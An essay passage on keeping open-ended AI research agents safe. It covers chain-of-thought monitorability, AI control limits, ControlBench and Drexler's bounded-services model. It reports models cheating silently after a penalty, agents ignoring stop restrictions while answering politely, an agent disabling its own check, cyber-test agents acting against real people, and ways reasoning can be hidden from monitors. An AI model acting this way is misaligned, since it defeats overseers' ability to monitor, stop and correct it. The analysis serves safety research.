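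Regulating the finished model may be simpler. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring three properties: how rigidly a model holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would train linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from a model's internal numbers. A controller would then shift those numbers until each estimate matched a chosen setting between −1 and 1. Regulators could require tests before release, set limits for each industry or impose a hard ceiling.

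This would catch a tendency wherever it came from, and developers could train on any records they liked. However, the proposal is untested, and none of its three properties is a drive to explore, so someone would have to show that a probe can detect such a drive. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and anyone with an open model's weights can run the model without the controller.

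Open-weight models weaken the data rule further. Luo and colleagues note that developers can copy a closed model's behaviour into an open one using only the closed model's outputs. Dennis and colleagues did this on a small scale by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the conversations they trained their Qwen models on. Harness-Zero likewise used Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol to train a Qwen model. A rule that bound only the companies behind those models wouldn't have stopped a research team from combining them. Providers could forbid such use in their terms of service, but requests for training data can look just like ordinary work.

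The equal-size barrier wouldn't stop outside parties either, since they can start from a larger open model. A voluntary rule could still matter at the companies with the strongest models, because a drive to explore would probably be most dangerous if trained into those models. Those companies also have the earlier versions of their models needed for a removal test.

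## What protection remains if the model searches or plans out of sight?

A scaffold can record everything that passes between calls to the model, but not the options the model considers within a call. In each round of Voyager, for example, GPT-4 replies with one next task, and the logged reply looks the same however many candidates GPT-4 compared.

This gap was probably small in 2023. Cotton-Barratt's argument relied on a model doing only limited computation for each token, which would force any long plan into text. If a model can plan more without writing, someone could read every file in the scaffold and still miss part of the search, and deleting text wouldn't remove that part.

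The scaffold still helps somewhat because, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, the model has no memory between calls and would lose any plan it hadn't written down. But the same model reading the same files may well arrive at the same plan again, just as a chess player who forgot every game would still tend to find the same good move.

### Making the model think out loud

One response is externalized reasoning oversight, which Tamera Lanham proposed in 2022. The model would write out its reasoning (its chain of thought), and people or programs would check it for signs of deception or other unwanted planning.

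The proposal depends on the reasoning being authentic, which involves three conditions:

- It is legible, so a person can follow it.
- It is complete, so no step that matters is missing.
- It is causally responsible for the conclusion, so the text isn't a justification the model made up afterwards.

Suppose a self-improving agent writes that it will change its logging format because the old one is slow. This explanation is legible, but it is incomplete if the model also preferred the new format because a checker can't read it. If the model would have made the change whatever it wrote about speed, the explanation wasn't causally responsible for the change.

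Researchers can test the causal condition by changing some of the words in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If the reasoning mentions a $40 budget, and the agent makes the same choice after someone changes the figure to $4,000, the budget probably didn't affect the choice. Completeness matters most for hidden search, but it is harder to test because nobody has a list of the steps a text leaves out.

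The method must also be competitive. If a model that reasons openly does much worse than one trained end to end, developers will have little reason to use it.

### Splitting the reasoning into steps

Researchers at Ought, which built tools for this kind of reasoning, agreed that the direction was promising but differed with Lanham mainly over training. Her proposal left open whether developers could optimise the whole reasoning process for good final answers, and Ought's researchers wanted to avoid optimising it that way. They would split a question into steps and give each step to a model call that doesn't see the larger context.

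One example task was to determine whether a scientific paper used a placebo and, if so, what it was. One model call might find the passages about the control group, another might decide whether each passage describes a placebo, and a third might name the substance. A program records each call's input and output, so a person can find the step that went wrong.

This design makes the recorded reasoning more complete, because a call that sees one passage and answers yes or no has little information to plan with. It also makes the recorded steps the actual cause of the final answer, because later calls have only those steps to work from.

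Splitting the work into small calls suits open-ended search only partly. A small call could check whether a proposed task resembles those already in the archive. But deciding what to try next usually requires most of the archive, and a model given that much in one call could search out of sight. Splitting the work may also reduce performance. Malena, an agent that Brilliantov and colleagues let work in one long session, won medals more often than agents with a more structured search.

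### Decisions that are easier to make than to explain

One objection to Lanham's proposal is that people and models can make many decisions more easily than they can justify them. A controller for a fusion reactor, for example, would perform much worse if it had to explain every adjustment in words. Requiring explanations would hurt performance less in mathematics and programming, where people can check a result however the model found it. One reply was that AI might transform the economy through these fields alone, because so much work now happens on computers.

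The objection seems strong for open-ended search. Experienced researchers often choose a project on a hunch they can't fully defend. An agent that had to justify every choice might drop good hunches or invent reasons for them. Invented reasons would be worse for oversight, because the written record would look complete even though those reasons didn't cause the choice.

If developers reward a model during training only for correct conclusions, its reasoning may also drift away from ordinary language, since the model can benefit from packing more meaning into each word than people do. Developers could penalise the drift, but that might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

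### From a proposal to a safety method

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that the whole industry monitor models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. They include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which compete with one another, and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile.

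AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures it with a simple product:

score = share of bad cases the monitor flags × share of good cases it clears

A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. The study found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

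A model's written reasoning can be informative because the model needs it or because the model tends to write it out. The need protects more than the tendency, since a model can't leave out steps it relies on. Research from late 2026 suggests that both the need and the tendency are weakening.

### How much can a model do without writing it down?

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how oversight might erode. By December, tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results to a general audience.

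One test used mathematics problems that the model had to solve without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). No model tested earlier had solved problems rated above about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar result with a wider set of tasks. The task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this time horizon would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They quote AISI's mathematics figure as 30 minutes, not 40, but both are much higher than six.

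These figures measure the difficulty of competition problems, which differ from planning tasks. A model that can solve such a problem without writing out its reasoning may still need to write when it has to choose among hundreds of archived experiments. But it is no longer safe to assume that a model can do only trivial work between the words it writes.

Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seems to be one cause. Researchers measure it by perplexity:

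perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words. If p rises to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. This is a problem for oversight because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A developer might have to accept a weaker model to avoid this effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

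OpenAI found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover mentions a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Gai and colleagues' theorem, which shows that a model can't answer every path-finding problem at once, assumes a fixed number of layers. If a model could loop more times on larger problems, the theorem would no longer apply to it, and more of a search could happen inside one call.

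### Can models choose what their reasoning shows?

The other reason to expect informative reasoning is habit, which protects less if a model can control what it writes. AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

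The difficulty with long texts is mildly reassuring for open-ended search, because such a search can run for weeks. It is less reassuring if the important decision takes only a few lines.

The evidence on what causes models' ability to control their reasoning is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it. In two families of open-weight models, the ability grew with size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. The effect of training probably depends on what is rewarded, but these two results don't establish that.

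The trend also depends on which models one compares. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Korbak, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "deeply worried" by the decline, according to the trade news site The Stack. He called reading a model's reasoning a core part of OpenAI's strategy against misalignment and said there was "no good substitute now".

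### A penalty that made cheating quieter

An accident at Google showed how training can make written reasoning less informative. A penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng quotes:

- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
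- Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first number would be misleading by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start, and the 26% rise means that it later cheated 1,260 times over the same number of tasks.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
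| Cheating not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer who watched only the model's vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating at a roughly constant rate throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was one small experiment.

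The same thing could happen in a search with a frozen model. An outer loop that gave higher scores to agents with harmless-looking notes would favour agents that left worrying content out, whether or not they behaved any better.

### Training for more informative reasoning

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. They use mutual information:

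information = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H measures uncertainty in bits, before and after someone reads the reasoning. Suppose an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict which it is with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning reduced the uncertainty by 0.53 bits. Reasoning unrelated to the output doesn't reduce it at all.

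They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for satisfying one, which Google's penalty did by accident.

But reasoning can predict an output well and still leave out the search behind it. An agent that writes "I will examine the network next" and then does so would score highly. Yet the sentence doesn't show what else the agent considered or why it chose the network, and those details may matter most in open-ended search.

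### Planning for a model that doesn't cooperate

All of these methods try to make the model's thinking visible. AI control allows for the possibility that they fail. Developers plan as if the model might work against its overseers, and they limit what it can do. A 2024 paper on AI control by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues states the aim in its subtitle, "Improving safety despite intentional subversion". *Monitoring Monitorability* treats control as one of two broad ways to make models safe to deploy, along with alignment, which aims to make the model behave well in the first place.

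One can plan this way without believing that a model is hostile, just as a bank can limit how much each cashier pays out without assuming that any of them is a thief.

Readable scaffolds are useful here for a different reason than the one Cotton-Barratt emphasised. People may not be able to see what the model plans, but they can see what the code lets it do. Take the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds. Suppose the payment program refuses any refund over $50 and allows 20 a day:

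greatest daily loss from refunds = $50 × 20 = $1,000

That maximum is the same whether the agent is honest, confused or following a plan it worked out silently. An instruction in the prompt to be careful with refunds sets no such maximum.

Three kinds of limit work this way in an open-ended search.

| Limit | What the code does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Counts calls, money or hours and ends the run at a maximum | How the agent uses its allowance |
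| Permissions | Withholds files, passwords and connections | Anything the agent can still reach |
| Stopping | Ends the process from outside the model | The effects of earlier actions |

Budgets matter more in open-ended search than in ordinary tasks because the search has no natural end. Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of leading to a harmful action, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 39% over 500 calls (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and almost 100% over 10,000. A model that chose when to cause harm wouldn't follow this formula, so against such a model a budget is better seen as a cap on total damage.

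These guarantees also require that the agent can't change the code that enforces them. The Darwin Gödel Machine protected its rule for picking parents but let the agent rewrite the logging code that its checker depended on. Similarly, a spending limit doesn't reliably constrain an agent that can edit the file containing it.

People can also set the permissions too loosely. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. Of these changes, tighter internet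 access is most clearly a limit that works even if the agents aren't honest about their plans.

Strict permissions reduce performance, because a search with very little access discovers less. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, access to files and a command line was the only addition that clearly helped a strong model.

### Do agents yield when told to stop?

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that good behaviour on average doesn't guarantee that people can stop an agent. They define controllability as the ability to interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a running system reliably, without making it less useful the rest of the time. They give five requirements:

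- Authority means that safety constraints and orders with higher priority override the agent's task.
- Interruptibility means that a stop takes effect in time and also ends work the agent has passed to others or is attempting by another route.
- Runtime enforceability means that the system blocks forbidden actions while it runs and doesn't rely on training alone.
- Persistence means that a restriction still applies many steps later.
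- Auditability means that the system logs interventions and decisions in a form people can inspect.

Li and colleagues built ControlBench to see how far current agents fall short. It has 900 risky tasks in six categories, each combining a goal with a restriction and an action that the agent shouldn't complete. An agent fails if it keeps pursuing the forbidden action. The researchers tested OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5.2, first without additions, then with public safety skills, and then with a system that selects skills automatically.

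| Agent | All tasks | Gathering information about internal systems | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| With safety skills | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| With automatic skill selection | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The figures are failure rates. The safety skills prevented about 45 failures out of 567, which helps but falls far short of control. In many cases, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and carried on towards the same goal. Li and colleagues write that agents often treat control signals as "conversational preferences". An overseer who read only the agent's polite reply could easily think the agent had obeyed.

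The category with the highest failure rate covers looking through internal files, tools and permissions. This should worry people who build open-ended agents, because an exploring agent constantly does something close to this. A restriction on looking around therefore conflicts directly with an instruction to find something new.

Li and colleagues created the tasks with adversarial prompts and kept the ones that posed a clear conflict, so these rates don't estimate how often agents ignore people in normal use. The experiment tested skills added to an agent, not a separate layer that blocks its actions. The results are therefore good evidence that adding safety skills isn't enough, but they don't measure how well hard limits work.

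Li and colleagues propose a control layer between the agent and its tools. It would turn rules into conditions that a program can check, track which restrictions are active, and pause or end a run when necessary. They present this as a design target, and nobody has tested the whole system. They also say it could block useful work, add new ways to fail, and raise the question of who gets to interrupt whom.

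An ordinary outer loop already has some of the required features. It can stop making calls, withhold a tool and store a restriction in a file that the agent can't edit. Authority is harder to provide, because someone has to decide in advance which orders take priority. Auditability would cover the agent's actions and the interventions, but not the options the model rejected without writing them down. Dividing the work among separate services could limit what any one call can see and do.

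Limits on the agent's actions don't make the results of its search safe to use. Lean can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters how many ideas the model considered in secret. But no program can confirm that a plan for a drug trial or a company reorganisation serves the people who asked for it. An agent with no internet access and an hour left in its budget could still hand over a bad plan, and someone outside the sandbox could carry it out.

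## Would building AI as bounded services keep the search outside the model?

If a single agent proposes work, judges it and carries it out, a bias or hidden plan in its model can affect every step. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes dividing the work among AI systems that each do a limited job. In an open-ended search, this division would leave people and ordinary code to control whether the search continues.

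### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes general intelligence as something a collection of services can have even if no single system acts as a general agent. He calls the full collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task. In his main example, translation, a very good system might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, but it only has to turn one text into another, and then the task is over.

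The collection is general because some of its services develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. Development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, and build and test a predictor. Other services would monitor it in use and upgrade it. The predictor wouldn't contain the services that built it. AI could still improve quickly, because better tools would help build better tools, but no agent would need to rewrite itself.

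Drexler also expects training to make services narrower. Abilities that a task doesn't need use computation, so strong optimisation should remove them. He expects this provided that the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and that training penalises wasted resources and side effects. Open-ended search fits these conditions poorly. If a service's job is to find something new, almost anything might be relevant, so there is little off-task behaviour for training to remove.

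Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model doesn't require keeping exploration out of the weights. Drexler discusses agents trained with curiosity bonuses, including the one that Pathak and colleagues tested on Super Mario Bros., and argues that developers could apply the skills these agents learn to bounded tasks. He also thinks basic AI research could be open-ended and fast without being dangerous, because it produces building blocks that people then decide how to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine casts some doubt on this claim, since its search produced only code, but one version of that code disabled the check on its own behaviour.

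### Separating plans from actions

In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to language models and called it the open agency model. It assigns the parts of a large task to separate roles:

1. People give a goal to several generative models as a prompt, and the models write a variety of plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, which helps people to choose. Most plans go no further.
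3. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
4. Separate monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Another component has to be able to act on the plans, so they can't stay hidden inside one model. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This makes the system easier to audit, although a written plan shows what the system will do, not necessarily why the model proposed it.

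The open agency model defines roles without specifying which systems fill them. Drexler says that large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles, so an open agency could consist of one language model with four prompts.

### A research programme with a budget

Drexler's 2019 report sketches a design service that generates candidates, tests them and stores useful results in a shared library. An open-ended research programme, such as a company's indefinite search for better battery materials, could work in a similar way.

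A human research director writes a one-page charter and approves $20,000. In each round, the proposer reads the charter and the archive of past results and suggests 20 experiments. The evaluator scores each proposal, and ordinary code rejects any that exceed the cost limit or need forbidden chemicals. The executor runs the five highest-scoring proposals that remain, at $200 each, and adds the results to the archive. Ignoring the cost of the model calls, the money lasts for 20 rounds, in which the proposer suggests 400 experiments and the executor runs 100.

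| What keeps the search going | Where it sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop that starts each round | Code | The company's engineers |
| The request for new materials | Charter and prompts | The director and the engineers |
| Past results that suggest new ideas | Archive | The executor adds to it; people can edit it |
| A taste for certain kinds of experiment | The proposer's weights | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
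| The next $20,000 | A human decision | The director |

How the company scores the proposer also matters. If it rewards proposals for the benefit they bring overall, the expected score is

chance of approval × value if run

An experiment worth 10 points with a 30% chance of approval scores 3. If the proposer exaggerates and raises the chance to 90%, the score rises to 9, although the experiment is no better. Drexler recommends optimising advice for the results it would have if followed. The experiment then scores 10 regardless of its chance of approval, so exaggerating doesn't raise the score.

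That fix is sensible but incomplete in a loop with an archive. Only approved experiments produce results, so exaggerated proposals would still fill more of the archive. The proposer then reads the archive before it writes the next batch. The loop could partly correct for this by running a few randomly chosen rejected proposals.

When the money runs out, the code stops calling the models, so the proposer can't continue. The director reads the results and can renew the budget, rewrite the charter or end the programme. But chemicals already ordered will still arrive, and the archive and the proposer's preferences remain unchanged, so if the director renews the budget, the search resumes from where it stopped.

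A bounded budget can be renewed indefinitely, and twelve monthly budgets that share an archive make a year-long open-ended search. The limit protects people only if the director actually decides each time whether to renew. If code automatically renewed the budget whenever scores improved, the programme would again be an agent that decides for itself whether to continue.

A conscientious director can also apply selection pressure by accident. *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler's follow-up essay, points out that people keep and copy systems whose results appeal to them, which favours systems that please people even if nobody intended it. A director who runs ten programmes and renews the three with the most exciting reports will get more exciting reports over time, even if none of the models is pursuing renewal.

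### Can the work be divided?

Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted that services could compete with a single agent. He argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

His first reason is that many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the comments. Many tasks also require the same abilities, so merging the services that need them may be more efficient.

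This applies strongly to the proposer. Choosing the next battery experiment well may require understanding all the previous ones, and a company that divided the archive among ten narrow proposers might get worse ideas. The success of Malena, Brilliantov and colleagues' single-session agent supports Ngo here. The evidence is weaker for the other roles. Running an approved experiment or checking its cost doesn't require the same overall view.

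Ngo also worried about the service that combines the others. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to manage plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, in which case the dispute is about how much the division would reduce performance. In the battery programme, the overseer is a short piece of code that can't form goals, but this works only because the programme has a fixed routine. A company that wanted the system to reorganise its own research would need a much more capable overseer.

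### Would someone reassemble the services?

Even if services work well, someone could connect them into an agent. One commenter on the 2019 report argued that a plan maker, a plan executor and an internet connection might be enough. Drexler mostly agrees. He writes that combinations of services could reproduce everything a unified agent does, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it. He also warns that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

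His defence is that the services would come first and could help people prepare, for example by testing and monitoring any agents that followed. That depends on a delay between the services and the agents, and the commenter saw little reason to expect one, because whoever had the services could connect them immediately. The objection looks right for language models, since developers were building agents from them within months of GPT-4's release.

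Nate Soares argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that if developers split AI into services, either the services will lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them will contain "enough AGI" to bring back the whole problem of making an AI's goals match people's. He also expects undivided systems to become dangerous before people with narrow services can do anything about it. He presents this as a reply to an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may have misrepresented the real one.

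Drexler accepts half of the dilemma, since he doesn't assume that services have to be weak. He argues that several very capable but untrustworthy systems can be safer together than any one alone. The system that writes proposals may be brilliant and have bad goals, but it can do nothing else, and different systems check its proposals for faults. He also expects collusion between such systems to be fragile if they have different histories, information and objectives.

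Soares seems right that dividing the work doesn't make the proposer's goals good. If the proposer has a hidden preference in its weights, assigning it the role of proposer doesn't remove that preference. But the division can limit the damage, and his argument doesn't show that such limits are useless. They are most useful when people can easily test a proposal, since otherwise a critic may be no better than the director at spotting its flaws.

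### The economic pull towards agents

The writer Gwern makes a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay written in 2016 and revised since. Tool AIs give people information and leave them to act on it, while agent AIs act on their own. Gwern argues that people want results more than advice on how to get them, and that competitors who let AI act will beat those who wait for human approval.

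The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which says that any step that isn't sped up limits how much a process can gain from speeding up the others. Suppose the battery programme takes 30 days per budget, including one day for the director's review. If the AI and laboratory work becomes 10 times faster, a cycle takes 2.9 + 1 = 3.9 days, and the review takes up 26% of it. If the work becomes 100 times faster, a cycle takes 1.29 days and the review takes up 78%. However fast the other work becomes, the programme can't run more than 30 times faster than it did at the start unless the company shortens or removes the review.

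Drexler replies that high-level decisions need quality more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so a hurried director can choose from a short list. He expects senior people to keep their authority, because giving it up brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. The director could also approve larger budgets less often, but each approval would then cover more experiments that no person had considered.

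The human's contribution can decline under this arrangement, as it did in "advanced chess", where human players choose among moves that a program suggests. According to Gwern, the humans contributed a great deal at first, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A research director whose choices made results worse would come under similar pressure to stop choosing. However, the director also decides what the research is for, a decision chess players don't face because everyone agrees on what winning means.

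Gwern's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that chooses its own experiments learns more from each result than one that has to use whatever data it gets. For example, a trial that adapts as results come in can often stop after far fewer measurements than usual.

This is a good argument for letting AI systems choose experiments, but a weaker one for putting that choice in the weights. Many of the adaptive methods Gwern cites are ordinary algorithms that fit in a few lines of code. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly picks parents with a readable formula. In Gwern's other examples, a neural network learns where to direct its attention or how long to compute, so those choices happen inside the model. A developer who accepted the whole argument would want adaptive choices both in ordinary code and inside the model.

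### Drexler's review and the agents of 2026

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had taken the report to suggest that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. He considers the omission forgivable because the report came out just before GPT-2, and he credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge unified system.

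Drexler reviewed the report in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he acknowledged that one general technology could provide many of them. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that general agents are more complicated to build than services. He also thought such agents would probably be developed. But he still saw no persuasive case for preferring a single powerful agent, and he argued that general models are easy to specialise.

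*Role Architectures* develops that last point. A model that can do everything can also help design a set of roles and fill them all, and a new role may need only a new prompt. The essay argues that Sutton's "bitter lesson" doesn't count against this, because it concerns how developers build and train models, not how they organise the work afterwards. That seems only partly right. Developers now also train models on long agent tasks from start to finish, so models can also learn through training how to organise the work.

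The agents of 2026 give each side some support. Claude Code fits Drexler's picture in some ways. It is a product for a particular kind of work, Anthropic develops the model separately from its use, and hooks let users put fixed checks between the model and its actions. But a single model can plan a change, make it and decide that the job is done. The work is divided mostly between the model and the code around it, and much less between different models.

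OpenClaw is closer to what the critics expected. If MJ Rathbun acted alone when it attacked a volunteer, as its operator says, it proposed, evaluated and carried out the attack itself. In an open agency, the attack would have been a proposal, and another service or person would have had the password to the blog. The operator could have set the agent up that way but told it to respond by itself. This is slight evidence against Drexler's expectation that people will keep their authority, though he was writing about senior decision makers with much more to lose.

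*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, says laboratories are trying to turn AIs into agents because it makes business sense and users want it. The two products fit that explanation, but they are only two examples and provide little evidence of how companies organise AI internally.

### When every role has the same weights

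Dividing the work among roles protects people less if one model fills them all, because its copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an evaluator misses 20% of bad proposals. If three evaluators made unrelated errors, all three would miss the same bad proposal with probability

0.2³ = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose the three are copies of one model, and that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from a blind spot in their shared weights. The other five points are random errors, which amount to about 5.9% of the remaining proposals. All three copies now miss a bad proposal with probability

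0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

If evaluators share a blind spot, adding more of them can reduce failures only so far. In a hypothetical case, extra evaluators might reduce failures from 20% to 15%, and adding a hundred more would hardly help. The blind spot matters most if the proposer has the same weights as the evaluators, because they may then approve exactly the proposals they should reject.

Drexler lists conditions that make deliberate collusion easier, including a small number of actors, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. An open-ended search on one model can easily meet all of these, because the same weights produce every decision over hundreds of rounds and every role can read in the archive what the others did. Drexler's remedy is to use many different critics with no memory, each seeing only what it needs. In the battery programme,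 the evaluator could see the charter and one proposal at a time, while a separate program checked the archive for duplicates.

Shared weights also complicate the claim that people can remove the drive to explore. Deleting the proposer's prompt ends the official search, but any tendency to explore would also be present in the executor. An executor assigned one experiment might start looking through the laboratory's files, much as gpt-oss-120b sometimes opened solution files without being told to explore. A removal test should therefore cover every role, particularly the executor, which has the most access. Whatever the test found, it would help to use code to limit the executor to the files and instruments for its current experiment.

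The company could also buy its evaluator from a different developer. That would give up some of the savings from using a single trained model, and the two models might still be similar, because developers often train models on other models' outputs. *Role Architectures* suggests fine-tuning for roles that differ too much for prompting alone, but copies of one model may still share a blind spot afterward. The company could measure how much the two models' blind spots overlap by giving both a few hundred proposals with known faults and counting the faults both miss.
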